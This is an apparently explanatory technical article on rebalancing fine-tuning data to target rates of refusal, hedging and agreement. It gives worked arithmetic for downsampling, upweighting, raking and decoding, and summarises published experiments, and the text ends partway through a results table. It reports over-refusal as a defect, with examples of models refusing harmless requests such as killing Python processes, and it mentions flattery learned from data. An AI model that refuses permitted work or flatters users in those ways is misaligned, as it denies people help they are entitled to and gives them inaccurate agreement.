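# Rebalancing fine-tuning data toward target rates of refusal, hedging and agreement

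## What does it mean to rebalance a fine-tuning dataset?

Fine-tuning means further training a language model on a chosen set of examples, after it has learned to predict text from a very large body of documents. The model learns from each example what a good reply looks like, and from the whole set how often to refuse a request, express doubt or side with the user. Rebalancing means changing those frequencies on purpose. The developer removes, reweights or rewrites examples until each kind of prompt has the mix of behaviours the developer wants.

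The most familiar reason to rebalance a dataset is over-refusal, where a model turns down harmless requests. Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of Claude 2.1, a 2023 model that would not explain how to "kill" Python processes on a server, on the grounds that it should not recommend harming processes. System prompts and safety filters also contribute to over-refusal, but Lambert calls changing the training data the accepted best practice for reducing it.

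Other developers want more refusal. *Safety for Whom?* (López-Ávila, García-Ferrero et al., 2026) started from a model that refused only 9.47% of requests for political manipulation and aimed to raise that rate. Developers also rebalance data to make a model admit ignorance or flatter its users less. Lambert traces some flattery to training data that puts too much weight on being supportive and too little on being accurate. Most of the published evidence concerns refusal, with much less on hedging or agreement.

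### How a chat model gets its habits

In supervised fine-tuning, developers collect prompts paired with ideal responses, and training raises the probability that the model gives each response to its prompt. Preference data consists of prompts that each have two or more responses, which a person or another model has ranked. Developers train a reward model on those rankings to score any response. In reinforcement learning, the chat model writes its own responses, the reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

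Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in a survey also called *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explain that developers use the later steps because people often find it easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one, and because qualities such as tone or harmlessness have no single correct response to imitate.

Their worked example happens to show how a model can learn a habit unintentionally. A user asks who the president of South Africa is. One model answers "Jacob Zuma". The other names Cyril Ramaphosa "as of my last update" and advises the user to check a recent source. The human rater prefers the second answer, which is both more up to date and more hedged, but the pair doesn't show which quality led to that preference. If raters prefer hedged answers often enough across a dataset, the reward model may start to reward hedging for its own sake.

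Preference data also has ratios, which are set by how often each behaviour wins and how often it loses. In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) trained a model at OpenAI on comparisons with three times as many good refusals as bad ones, and it refused every safe prompt in their evaluation set.

### Categories, strata and targets

A behaviour category is the kind of response an example shows, such as refusing, complying, hedging, abstaining, agreeing or disagreeing. A model refuses when it declines because the request is harmful, abstains when it declines because it does not know the answer, and hedges when it answers but expresses uncertainty. *Refusal Tokens* (Jain, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2024) uses "refusal" more broadly, for every case where the model declines, including when a question is incomplete or rests on a false premise. Refusal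 rates from different papers may therefore cover different kinds of response.

A context stratum is a group of prompts that call for the same behaviour policy, for example benign medical questions, or false claims made by the user. The target ratio is the share of each behaviour category that the developer wants within one stratum of the training data. The percentages in this table are invented to show the format:

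| Context stratum | Answer directly | Answer with a hedge | Abstain | Refuse | Agree | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign medical question | 90% | 10% | 0% | 0% | – | – |
| Request for help with a crime | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | – | – |
| Question about events after the model's training data ends | 0% | 10% | 90% | 0% | – | – |
| False claim by the user | – | – | – | – | 0% | 100% |
| True claim by the user | – | – | – | – | 100% | 0% |

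Each row adds up to 100%. There is no row for the whole dataset, because readers couldn't tell from a single figure, such as "8% refusals overall", which prompts the refusals belong to.

The policy Mu and colleagues wrote for their experiments has the same structure, with one response type for each kind of prompt. A request for criminal advice gets a hard refusal, meaning a short apology and a statement that the model cannot help. A request for self-harm methods gets a soft refusal, which acknowledges the user's emotional state but still declines. A request to classify or summarise a text about crime gets an answer. A table of this policy would contain only target rates of 0% or 100%. A target like 90/10 makes sense when either reply is acceptable, or when the stratum mixes prompts the developer can't practically separate.

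Rebalancing also requires assigning each existing response to a category, which is harder than it sounds. *Faithfulness vs. Safety* (2026), a study of medical question answering, sensibly counted a reply as an answer if it attempted the question, even if it also contained disclaimers, expressed uncertainty or recommended a clinician. It counted a reply made up only of safety advice as a refusal.

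Searching for stock phrases takes less work. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) applied a list of refusal phrases to a sample of 256 safety-training examples, and found that most of those containing a refusal opened with it and then gave a reason. Phrase matching works well on text that regular, but it will miss a reply that declines in unusual words, and it can't show whether a hedged reply goes on to answer the question.

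Human labellers also disagree, and they disagree more as the categories get finer. In *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal* (Zbib, Bazzi and Mohanna, 2026), two annotators labelled 300 model responses. They agreed 89% of the time on whether a response was a refusal, but only 78% of the time when choosing among five outcomes. If a developer tries to move a category from 12% to 10% of a stratum, the change could be smaller than the labelling error.

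### How acceptable examples add up to an unwanted rate

Suppose a user asks whether they can take ibuprofen and paracetamol together. A model could reply directly that most healthy adults can, within the dose limits on each packet. It could also reply more cautiously that this is usually fine but depends on the person's medical history, and that they should ask a pharmacist first. A medical reviewer could reasonably approve either reply.

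Suppose a dataset contains 10,000 benign medical questions of this sort, 3,000 of them paired with the cautious reply. A reviewer checks each example separately and approves them all. The dataset still trains the model to be cautious on 30% of ordinary medical questions, a rate that nobody chose and that isn't on any reviewer's form. Counting refusals would not reveal the problem, because the rule in *Faithfulness vs. Safety* classifies every one of those cautious replies as an answer.

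The 30% matters because of what supervised fine-tuning optimises. To keep the algebra short, assume that there are only two kinds of reply and that nothing in the questions predicts which kind they get. If the model gives the cautious reply with probability $p$, its average loss (the penalty that training tries to reduce) is

$$L(p) = -0.3\ln p - 0.7\ln(1-p).$$

This is smallest at exactly $p = 0.3$, where it is about 0.61. A model that was cautious only 5% of the time would have a loss of about 0.93, so training would push it towards more caution, even if every direct reply it gave was good. Lambert derives the general result that minimising the fine-tuning loss is equivalent to minimising a standard measure of the distance between the distribution of responses in the data and the model's distribution. The loss contains no term for whether a frequency is desirable.

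Real datasets make this worse. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) points out that developers assemble them from many sources, each built with its own behavioural goal, and may never audit the total. One of its experiments varied the number of training examples in which the model correctly rejects a false statement, and measured how often the trained model rejected true ones. When the researchers left out CoCoNot, a public dataset of requests that a model should decline or correct, the background rate of rebuttals fell, and the models still rejected over 90% of false statements.

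Catching this kind of problem requires examining the whole dataset. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026), researchers told an auditing model that a dataset usually instils a disposition through a consistent pattern across many examples, without stating it in any of them. They added that the data often shows no visible sign of the behaviour, although they had verified that every dataset in the study induced its behaviour.

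*Alignment Forecasting* (2026) uses GPT-5 as an auditor that reads roughly 100 to 200 rows of a 1,000-row dataset and lists each problematic pattern with the estimated share of rows that show it. Estimated shares are the right kind of output for rebalancing, but samples of this size make them imprecise. With 150 rows drawn at random, an estimate of a true 30% share can easily be off by 7 percentage points in either direction. If only 50 of those rows are medical questions, the margin of error for medical questions is nearly twice as wide.

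### Measuring the trained model

Two rates describe how often a trained model refuses. The benign refusal rate, $B$, is the share of harmless prompts that the model refuses. The harmful-prompt refusal rate, $H$, is the share of harmful prompts that it refuses. A developer normally wants a low $B$ and a high $H$. A model's measured pair of rates is its operating point, which Zbib and colleagues write as $B/H$.

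A single refusal rate, though convenient, doesn't show how often a model refuses harmless prompts and how often it refuses harmful ones. If a share $q$ of the test prompts is harmful, the overall refusal rate is $(1-q)B + qH$, and very different models can produce the same total. Zbib and colleagues tested models on 12,077 Arabic prompts, of which 10,823 were harmless and 1,254 harmful. Before any fine-tuning by the researchers, a model called Fanar refused 28.8% of the harmless prompts ($B$) and 74.7% of the harmful ones ($H$). One of their fine-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B refused 26.8% and 92.7%. Both models refuse about 34% of all the prompts, but Fanar fails to refuse a quarter of the harmful prompts and the tuned Llama fails to refuse about 7%. Since roughly nine in ten of the prompts are harmless, the overall rate depends mostly on $B$.

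Reporting $H$ alone is no better, because a model that refuses everything scores 100%. López-Ávila and colleagues saw a milder form of this problem. Their strongest refusal training raised refusal of political manipulation from 9.47% to 84.75%, but it also raised refusal of safe prompts from 2% to 74% on XSTest, a benchmark whose 250 safe prompts contain dangerous-sounding words or topics.

One operating point is plainly better than another only if it is at least as good on both rates and better on one. Often neither point qualifies. Zbib and colleagues had one version of Qwen2.5-7B at 18.6/92.4 and another at 13.7/89.5, and the choice between them depends on how bad each type of error is for the people deploying the model.

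$H$ counts refusals, not safe responses. Among 44 audited responses that did not effectively refuse a harmful prompt, 25 were harmful and the rest were partial refusals, confused replies or safe redirections. Both rates also depend on the judge's accuracy. On a balanced subset of the audit, the operating point was 16.7/82.0 with the automatic judge's labels and 23.3/76.7 with human labels, so differences of two or three points between models are somewhat suspect.

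### The ratio in the data is not the rate in the model

Developers have three operations for moving a stratum towards its target ratio:

- Downsampling removes examples of an over-represented category.
- Upweighting makes examples of a category count more, through a larger loss weight or repeated sampling.
- Regeneration keeps the prompt and replaces its response with one of another behaviour category.

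Any of these methods could cut the cautious share of the medical dataset from 30% to 10%. The trained model may be cautious at a different rate, so the developer has to measure that rate after training.

The calculation with $L(p)$ implies that the rate of caution in use will match the ratio in the data if the model has fitted its data perfectly and draws its replies at random from what it has learned. The two can differ widely if the model is instead set to always pick the most likely next word. Suppose all 3,000 cautious replies begin with "It depends", while the direct replies begin in dozens of different ways, none accounting for more than 5% of the examples. The model will then open with "It depends" every time, so the rate of caution will be close to 100%, although only 30% of the replies in the data are cautious. If all the direct replies began with "Yes" instead, the same setting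 would reduce the rate to about zero.

Models also keep habits from earlier training that a short round of fine-tuning does not erase. When Zbib and colleagues fine-tuned five models on mixtures of 95% benign examples and 5% refusals, the models' benign refusal rates ranged from 8.6% to 26.1%. Lambert argues that models heavily fine-tuned before release can be much harder to change, so a developer who wants to steer refusal is often better off starting from the base model.

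## How do downsampling, upweighting and regeneration reach a target?

Suppose a stratum of 1,000 benign medical prompts has 300 refusals and 700 answers, and the developer wants refusals to make up 5% of it. Downsampling, upweighting and regeneration can all reach that target, but they leave datasets of different sizes, and the same 5% can affect the model differently depending on which operation produced it.

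In the formulas below, $N$ is the number of examples in the stratum, $n_r$ the number of refusals, $n_c$ the number of answers (compliances), and $t$ the target share of refusals.

### From 30% to 5%

Downsampling keeps every answer and deletes refusals, usually at random. If $k$ refusals remain, the stratum has $k+n_c$ examples, so the developer needs

$$\frac{k}{k+n_c}=t,\qquad\text{which gives}\qquad k=\frac{t\,n_c}{1-t}.$$

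Here $k$ is 0.05 × 700 / 0.95, or about 36.8. The developer keeps 37 refusals and deletes 263, which leaves 737 examples in the stratum. An easy mistake is to keep 50 refusals because 50 is 5% of the original 1,000 examples. Refusals would then make up 6.7% of the remaining 750.

Upweighting keeps all 1,000 examples and makes each answer count $w$ times:

$$\frac{n_r}{n_r+w\,n_c}=t,\qquad\text{which gives}\qquad w=\frac{(1-t)/t}{n_c/n_r}.$$

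The top of that fraction is the target odds of an answer against a refusal, 19 to 1, and the bottom is the current odds, 7 to 3. This gives a weight of about 8.14, so the 700 answers count as 5,700 examples and the 300 refusals are 5% of a total of 6,000. Leaving the answers alone and giving each refusal a weight of 1/8.14 produces the same ratio. No finite weight on the answers brings the refusal share to exactly zero, so a developer who wants no refusals has to delete or rewrite them.

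Regeneration keeps $N$ fixed and replaces $m$ refusals with answers. The refusals that remain must number $tN$, so

$$m=n_r-tN=300-50=250.$$

The 250 rewrites are slightly fewer than the 263 deletions because each rewritten refusal also adds an answer. A person or model has to write those 250 answers, which can bring new habits into the data.

Many strata have more than two categories. In general, upweighting gives each example in category $k$ the weight $q_k/p_k$, called an importance weight, where $p_k$ is the category's current share and $q_k$ is its target share. For the medical stratum, the weights are 0.95/0.70, about 1.36, for answers and 0.05/0.30, about 0.17, for refusals. The first is still 8.14 times the second. With downsampling, the size of the largest stratum a developer can keep is the smallest value of $n_k/q_k$, where $n_k$ is the number of examples in category $k$. Answers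 set the limit here because 700 of them can fill 95% of only 737 examples, while 300 refusals could fill 5% of 6,000.

### What uneven weights cost

After upweighting, the stratum still has 1,000 examples, but they no longer contribute equally to training. The effective sample size is the number of equally weighted examples that would give an equally precise average. Suppose that each example supplies an independent measurement with variance $\sigma^2$. A weighted average of these measurements has variance $\sigma^2\sum w^2/(\sum w)^2$, and a plain average of $n$ of them has variance $\sigma^2/n$. Setting the two equal gives

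$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{(\sum w)^2}{\sum w^2}=\frac{6000^2}{300\times 1^2+700\times 8.14^2}\approx 771.$$

The 229 examples are missing because refusals make up 30% of the stratum but carry only 5% of its weight. Downsampling leaves 737 examples, so by this measure keeping the other 263 refusals at a low weight is worth only about 34 examples. The measure concerns noise in an average, such as the average gradient (the direction in which training adjusts the model's parameters). It doesn't measure the variety of the prompts, all 1,000 of which stay in the data when the refusals are kept at a low weight. It also relies on refusals and answers being equally variable, which is doubtful when many refusals use the same few phrases.

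Upweighting has a bigger advantage over downsampling when the developer wants more of a rare category. In the reverse of the example, a stratum has 50 refusals and 950 answers, and the target is 30% refusals. Downsampling would cut the answers to 117 and the stratum to 167 examples. Upweighting gives each refusal a weight of 8.14, the same factor as before, and the effective sample size is about 432. But 30% of the training weight then comes from only 50 texts.

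### The stratum's share of the whole dataset

Changing the ratio inside a stratum can also change the stratum's weight in the whole dataset. Suppose the medical prompts belong to a dataset of 10,000 examples.

| Operation on the medical stratum | Total weight of the stratum | Total weight of everything else | Medical share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10% |
| Downsampling | 737 | 9,000 | 7.6% |
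| Weighting each answer by 8.14 | 6,000 | 9,000 | 40% |
| Regeneration | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10% |

A developer who only wanted fewer refusals would not expect or want the stratum's share to be 40%. To restore the original share, the developer multiplies every weight in the stratum by the old total divided by the new one. That factor is 1,000/737, about 1.36, after downsampling, and 1/6 after upweighting. Because every weight is multiplied by the same factor, the refusal rate stays at 5%. Dividing the upweighting weights, 8.14 and 1, by six gives 1.36 and 0.17. These are the importance weights $q_k/p_k$, so a developer who uses them from the start doesn't need to make this correction.

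After downsampling, the developer can also restore the medical share without weights. They can add 263 new medical examples at the target ratio, 13 refusals and 250 answers. Or they can cut the other strata by the same proportion, from 9,000 examples to 6,633, which is simple but discards a lot of good data.

### Several targets at once

A developer may want to set the mix of languages or topics as well as the share of refusals, and adjusting one ratio usually disturbs the others. Iterative proportional fitting, also called raking, adjusts the data to match each target in turn and repeats until all of them hold. Survey statisticians use it to make a sample match known population totals.

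Suppose 800 of the medical prompts are in English and 200 are in Spanish, and the developer wants a 60/40 split between the languages along with 5% refusals. The table shows the total weight in each cell.

| Step | English refusals | Spanish refusals | English answers | Spanish answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 210 | 90 | 590 | 110 |
| Scale to 50 refusals and 950 answers | 35 | 15 | 801 | 149 |
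| Scale to 600 English and 400 Spanish | 25 | 37 | 575 | 363 |
| Repeat both steps until the totals settle | 20 | 30 | 580 | 370 |

The first language step pushes refusals back up to about 6%, so the procedure has to repeat. An example's final weight is its cell's final total divided by the cell's starting count, which is about 0.10 for an English refusal and 3.37 for a Spanish answer. Adding the second target reduces the effective sample size from 771 to about 547. Meeting both targets by deletion alone would leave only about 297 examples.

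Raking brings the totals to their targets but doesn't change the link between language and refusal. The odds of a refusal are 2.3 times as high in Spanish as in English both before and after raking. The overall refusal rate ends at exactly 5%, but the rate is 3.4% in English and 7.4% in Spanish. A developer who wants 5% in both languages has to treat them as separate strata and set all four cells directly. Raking also cannot fill an empty cell, because zero times any factor is zero. If the data had no Spanish answers, the developer would have to write some.

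Deletion can work toward more than one target. In *DT-Guard*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) trained a guard model, which labels prompts and responses as safe, unsafe or borderline. They aimed for a ratio of 5.5 to 4 to 0.5 between those labels, and also sampled across nine types of risk so that common types would not crowd out rare ones. The balancing cut the data from 1,121,574 examples to 811,897, and each label's share ended within one percentage point of its target.

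### Counting examples and counting tokens

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the training loss has a term for each token of the response. Refusals are often much shorter than answers, so their share of tokens can be far below their share of examples. If refusals have $\ell_r$ tokens, answers have $\ell_c$, and a share $r$ of examples are refusals, then

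$$\text{refusal share of tokens}=\frac{r\,\ell_r}{r\,\ell_r+(1-r)\,\ell_c}.$$

With 40-token refusals and 400-token answers, the original medical stratum has 12,000 refusal tokens out of 292,000, or about 4%. Although this stratum's problem was over-refusal, anyone who read the 5% target as a share of tokens would conclude that it had too few refusals and raise them to about 34% of examples.

The share of examples is the better guide because of how the loss treats the start of a response. For a prompt $x$ and a response $y$, Liu and colleagues give the standard form:

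$$\mathcal{L}=-\sum_{j=1}^{|y|}\log p(y_j\mid x,\,y_{<j}).$$

Each term scores the prediction of one token, given the prompt and the response tokens before it. Every response has one first token, however long it is, so the stratum supplies 1,000 first-token predictions, 300 of them from refusals. If those refusals open with "I'm sorry", the loss at that position pushes the model towards opening that way 30% of the time. The remaining tokens of a refusal come after it has begun, so they mainly train the model to finish refusals it has already started.

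Some refusals and answers share an opening, such as "I understand your concern". The first token that differs then determines whether the response is a refusal or an answer. Each response still has only one such token, so the same counting applies.

Jain and colleagues put a special token at the start of every training response, one for refusals and another for answers, so that the model predicts which kind of response it will give before writing it. A developer can then read the probability of the refusal token and set the threshold above which the model must produce that token. This changes the refusal rate without retraining, whereas the usual approach is to rebalance the data and train again. Jain and colleagues caution that a response may still not match its token.

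Counting first tokens works only if the loss gives each of them the same weight. Some training code averages the loss within each example before combining examples. The first token then has a weight of 1/40 in a 40-token refusal and 1/400 in a 400-token answer. At these lengths, refusals in the original stratum would carry about 81% of the first-token weight instead of 30%. Averaging over all the tokens in a batch has the same effect when each batch holds a single example.

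Training on later tokens can also indirectly affect the first one, because the same parameters produce every prediction. *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT* (2026) works out the effect of one training step across several tokens and shows that an update for one token can raise or lower the scores at another. The example-level ratio is therefore a good but inexact first estimate of what the loss rewards at the start of a response.

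### Loss weights against repeated sampling

A developer can upweight answers by multiplying their loss or by drawing them more often during training. Papers name these methods inconsistently. *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) uses "reweighting" to mean changing how often training draws each example. *The Group Robustness is in the Details* (LaBonte, Hill and colleagues, 2024) calls that "upsampling" and uses "upweighting" only for multiplying the loss.

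If training computed the gradient over the entire dataset at each step, the choice between loss weights and repeated sampling would make no difference, because doubling an example's loss has the same effect as including it twice. *Upsample or Upweight?* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2024) proves this equivalence and shows where it fails. In practice, each step uses a small random batch. With loss weights, about 30% of the examples in a medical batch are refusals with low weights, and the rest are answers with higher weights. With repeated sampling, about 5% are refusals, and all examples count equally. Both methods give the same gradient on average, but it varies more from batch to batch with loss weights.

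Li and colleagues illustrate the extra variance with the sum $\sum_k q_k^2/p_k$, which is 1 for repeated sampling. The sum is about 1.30 for the medical stratum, which equals $N/n_{\text{eff}}$, or 1,000/771, and about 2.3 for the reversed stratum, with 50 refusals and a 30% target. The choice of method therefore matters more when a few examples carry large weights.

Their experiments trained translation models on Romanian, which had 600,000 sentences, and another language with tens of millions. In the run with Czech and Romanian, the variance of gradient size between batches was 2.25 with loss weights and 0.62 with repeated sampling. Repeated sampling learned faster in every setting tested, but both methods reached the same validation loss after enough training. *Exploring Deep Neural Networks via Layer-Peeled Model* (2021) also finds, in an analysis of updates on one example at a time,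 that oversampling can have much lower variance than weighting.

The drawback of this faster learning was overfitting. With heavy repetition, the models got better on the Romanian training sentences and worse on new ones before they had finished learning French. Li and colleagues therefore oversample the small language early on and then return to the natural proportions. That makes sense when the goal is competence in every language, but it would be a poor fit for a refusal target, because the last phase would train the model on 30% refusals again.

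Over a short run, repeated sampling resembles downsampling. Idrissi and colleagues point out that $d$ random draws from a category of $n$ examples include, on average, $n(1-(1-1/n)^d)$ different ones. In 1,000 draws from the medical stratum at the target ratio, about 50 are refusals, covering about 46 of the 300 available. Downsampling would have kept 37. The main difference is that repeated sampling gradually brings in the rest over a longer run.

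### Why weights can lose their effect

If a model can only use one refusal probability for every prompt in the medical stratum, training moves that probability to the share of refusals in the data, as the calculation with $L(p)$ showed. Importance weights lower the weighted share from 30% to the developer's target of 5%. This works because such a model cannot fit both the refusals and the answers, so its refusal probability depends on their relative weights.

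If a model is flexible enough to give each prompt its own probability of refusal, it can avoid a compromise by refusing the 300 prompts that have refusals and answering the other 700, which brings every term of the loss close to zero. Multiplying a term by 8.14 makes it larger but does not move its minimum. *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT* makes the same point in terms of gradients. At a single token, a weight rescales the training step without changing its direction, and the step shrinks to zero as the prediction approaches the recorded token. The weights therefore have no further effect once the model fits every example.

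How such a model treats new prompts is a harder question, and the clearest theory covers simple classifiers. A linear classifier separates two classes of examples with a straight boundary. When a boundary can separate the training examples perfectly, long training with the usual loss leads to the boundary farthest from the nearest examples on both sides. Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021) explain in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* that weights don't affect this boundary, because a weight of 3 is equivalent to including an example three times, and the extra copies don't change which examples are nearest. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) give a formal theory of this in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, and Wang and colleagues note that the result extends to some non-linear networks.

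Repeated sampling doesn't move the boundary either, because it also only adds copies. Deletion can move the boundary if it removes one of the nearest examples, as Idrissi and colleagues note. Regeneration changes the data more directly by replacing the refusals to 250 prompts with answers, so a model that fits every example will answer those prompts.

### What classifier experiments found

Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, tested whether the effect of weighting also fades in realistic networks. They trained image classifiers on 5,000 cat images and 5,000 dog images, with weights favouring one class or the other by up to 256 to 1. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the networks labelled as dogs, but after 1,000 epochs (complete passes through the data) this effect had disappeared. Deleting training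 images from one class did shift the predictions, and weighting the loss to compensate did not shift them back.

They also fine-tuned BERT, a small language model from 2018, to decide whether two sentences have the same meaning. The effect of the weights again disappeared, but with the more extreme weights this took over 100 epochs. Developers normally fine-tune BERT for three or four, so more extreme weights probably still have an effect in a short fine-tuning run.

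Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, explain the timing with a simplified network they can analyse exactly. Without loss weights, the network learns to tell common classes apart first and rare classes last. Suitable weights make it learn all these distinctions at about the same rate, but it reaches the same end state either way. They demonstrate this on handwritten digits, with 100 examples of each common digit and 10 of each rare one. The unweighted network began to separate the rare digits from each other around step 183, while the weighted one had improved on all the digits by step 70.

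Stopping early therefore preserves the effect of the weights. L2 regularisation, which penalises large parameter values, preserves some of it too. Byrd and Lipton find this awkward, because the effect of a weight then depends on the size of an unrelated penalty. Wang and colleagues blame the standard loss, which falls exponentially as an example gets further from the boundary. When they replaced it with one that falls more slowly, weights worked again, and test accuracy was up to 9% better than with the weighted standard loss. In their theoretical analysis, though, a good weight was roughly the cube of the imbalance between the classes, so the simple odds formula may not give the best weight even where weights keep their effect.

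Deletion lost less accuracy than repeated sampling over long training. Idrissi and colleagues compared balancing methods on two image datasets and two text datasets, scoring each classifier on the group where it did worst, such as blond men in a set of celebrity photographs. With only weak regularisation and no early stopping, accuracy on the worst group fell by 12 points with repeated sampling across groups and by 1.5 points with deletion. This form of deletion required group labels. When they used deletion to balance only the main classes, the average result was worse than with no balancing, possibly because some of the rarest groups lost most of their members.

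LaBonte and colleagues found the same weakness in a dataset of bird photographs. Most of its landbirds appear against land, so deleting landbirds at random left very few against water. With loss weights or repeated sampling, accuracy on the worst group collapsed as training went on in the two datasets with the largest class imbalances. They attribute this to overfitting on a small group that training had emphasised too heavily. They got better results on two of three datasets by combining the methods, deleting part of the larger class and then sampling the classes evenly.

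A developer could do something similar with the reversed stratum of 50 refusals and 950 answers. Cutting the answers to 400 reduces the weight that each refusal needs from 8.14 to 3.43. The effective sample size is then about 331, compared with 167 for deletion alone and 432 for weighting alone. In one pass through the smaller stratum, repeated sampling would draw each refusal about 2.7 times, down from six. This is less necessary for the original medical stratum, because the category given more weight there has 700 examples.

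These classifiers choose one label from a short list, while a chat model writes a whole response, so the results are background and not evidence about refusal rates. They also give mixed indications of whether weighting would work on large language models. *Thumb on the Scale* (2025) cites earlier work in which weights had less effect on larger models. But LaBonte and colleagues found that BERT never completely fitted one of their text datasets, even in long training, and weights can keep working as long as some errors remain. Reweighting is still in use, and *Data Optimization for LLMs* (2026), a survey, ranks it among the most prominent tools for optimising training data.

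A developer can check whether the weights still affect a particular model by looking at the probability it gives to the recorded opening of each training response. If that probability is close to 1 for nearly all of them, including refusals, the weights now have little effect. This is less likely when the same question appears in the data once with an answer and once with a refusal. The model can't give both openings a probability close to 1, so the weights still affect how it divides probability between them.

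## Does the trained model's refusal rate follow the ratio in its data?

Putting fewer refusals in the data normally makes a model refuse less, but the size of the change is hard to predict. Training reproduces the data's proportion of refusals only among prompts the model cannot distinguish, and even for those prompts the refusal rate depends on how the model's output is sampled.

### From probabilities to refusals

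A model might be trained on 100 harmless prompts that it can't tell apart, 30 of them paired with refusals. As with the cautious medical replies, its refusal rate in use then depends on decoding, the procedure that picks each token. Sampling at temperature 1, which draws tokens with the learned probabilities, gives about 30% refusals. If all the refusals share one opening and all the answers share another, greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely token, gives no refusals. It would give 100% refusals if 60 of the prompts were paired with them.

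Temperatures between 0 and 1 fall between these cases. With two possible openings, temperature $T$ turns a learned refusal probability $p$ into

$$p_T=\frac{p^{1/T}}{p^{1/T}+(1-p)^{1/T}}.$$

At a sampling temperature of 0.5, a 30% refusal rate falls to about 16% and a 60% rate rises to about 69%. Two developers could therefore train identical models on identical data and still see different refusal rates if they sample at different temperatures.

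A model can tell many real prompts apart. Suppose 50 of the 100 prompts ask about drug doses and 50 about diet, and that 27 of the 30 refusals are to dose questions and 3 are to diet questions. A model that distinguishes only the two topics learns refusal probabilities of 54% for dose questions and 6% for diet questions. Sampling still gives an overall refusal rate of 30%, but with greedy decoding the model refuses every dose question and no diet questions, so it refuses 50% of the prompts.

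Suppose the developer then rewrites three refusals as answers, which lowers the share of refusals in the data to 27%. If all three responded to dose questions, the refusal probability for that topic drops to 48% and the greedy refusal rate falls from 50% to zero. If all three responded to diet questions, the greedy rate doesn't change. The overall ratio is the same in both cases, so the developer can't use it to predict the result without knowing something about which prompts the model groups together.

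### How refusals spread to other prompts

Training on an example also affects how the model responds to prompts that it *can* tell apart from that example. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, mixed 20,000 ordinary instruction examples with 1,000 harmful prompts paired with refusals, so refusals were just under 5% of the data. After training on this mixture, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B resisted over 90% of harmful prompts, but they also refused more than 20% of harmless prompts that sounded harmful, such as a question about how to eliminate jobs at a company.

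Lu and colleagues explain the spread with an approximation for a single training step. When the model trains on prompt $x$ with response $y$, the probability of the same response to another prompt $x'$ changes roughly in proportion to a similarity score:

$$\Delta P(y\mid x')\propto K(x',x).$$

The score $K$ is high when a change to the model's parameters affects its output on two prompts similarly. It was estimated at the first token of the response, for 25 harmful prompts, 25 harmful-sounding ones and 25 ordinary ones. The similarity between harmful and harmful-sounding prompts was high throughout training, so training on refusals of harmful prompts also made the model more likely to refuse harmful-sounding ones. Even for an ordinary question about how hurricanes form, the refusal probability reached about 10% in the early and middle parts of training, though this figure is only an illustration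 because it comes from one prompt on the smallest model tested.

By the same reasoning, answers to harmless prompts should bring the refusal rate back down. The final rate depends on the balance between these influences and on how the model behaved before fine-tuning.

### Five models trained on refusals alone

Zbib and colleagues ran 130 training runs on five instruction-tuned models. ALLaM-7B and Fanar-1-9B are mainly for Arabic, while Llama-3-8B, Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B are multilingual. The refusal examples paired refusals with harmful prompts translated into Modern Standard Arabic from BeaverTails, a public safety dataset. The benign examples came from a separate Arabic instruction dataset. None of the test prompts appeared in training.

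The language model Qwen3Guard labelled each response as a refusal or not. Its labels matched the final human labels on 88.7% of the 300 audited responses (95% confidence interval 85.3% to 91.7%). Aya Expanse 32B, a model from another developer, matched on 91.0%, but the difference wasn't conclusive. Qwen3Guard matched the human labels on 86.7% of responses from Qwen models and 90.0% of the others. The sample was too small to show whether its accuracy differs on responses from its own model family.

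As a diagnostic, the researchers first trained each model only on refusals. The table shows each model's operating point, $B/H$, in percent.

| Model | Before training | 5 steps | 10 steps | 30 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALLaM | 19.3/86.0 | 30.0/92.3 | 99.9/100 | 99.9/100 | 100/100 |
| Fanar | 29.2/74.6 | 46.3/87.5 | 96.0/99.9 | 96.8/100 | 97.1/100 |
| Llama | 10.4/79.9 | 26.5/92.7 | 100/100 | 100/100 | 100/100 |
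| Qwen 3B | 9.5/71.0 | 9.5/72.3 | 15.7/85.2 | 82.8/100 | 93.7/100 |
| Qwen 7B | 8.2/70.0 | 9.4/74.2 | 18.4/92.0 | 85.4/99.8 | 94.9/100 |

ALLaM, Fanar and Llama went from refusing some benign prompts to refusing nearly all of them within 320 training examples, at 32 examples per step. The Qwen models took about three times as long to pass 80% refusal. Minimizing the loss should produce this collapse, because no example trains the model to answer and a model that refuses everything fits the data perfectly.

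After 10 steps of training on nothing but refusals, Qwen 7B was at 18.4/92.0. A full pass through a mixture of 95% benign examples and 5% refusals brought the same model to 18.8/92.0. The two runs reached almost the same operating point with ratios at opposite extremes, so the ratio predicts little unless the amount of training is also known. The refusal-only point was also very unstable, and five steps later $B$ was 38.6%.

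### The same models on mixed data

Adding benign examples stopped the collapse. In this table, "70/30" means 70% benign examples and 30% refusals, and dashes mark mixtures missing from the main sweep.

| Benign/refusal data | ALLaM | Fanar | Llama | Qwen 3B | Qwen 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 19.4/86.2 | 28.8/74.7 | 10.6/79.6 | 9.5/71.1 | 8.3/69.9 |
| 70/30 | 28.1/94.7 | – | 35.9/95.5 | 35.3/96.3 | 30.6/96.0 |
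| 75/25 | 27.7/94.4 | 14.9/88.2 | – | – | – |
| 80/20 | 25.8/94.7 | 13.3/86.8 | 34.9/96.2 | 32.4/95.8 | 27.8/95.8 |
| 85/15 | 24.1/94.3 | 13.9/86.0 | – | – | – |
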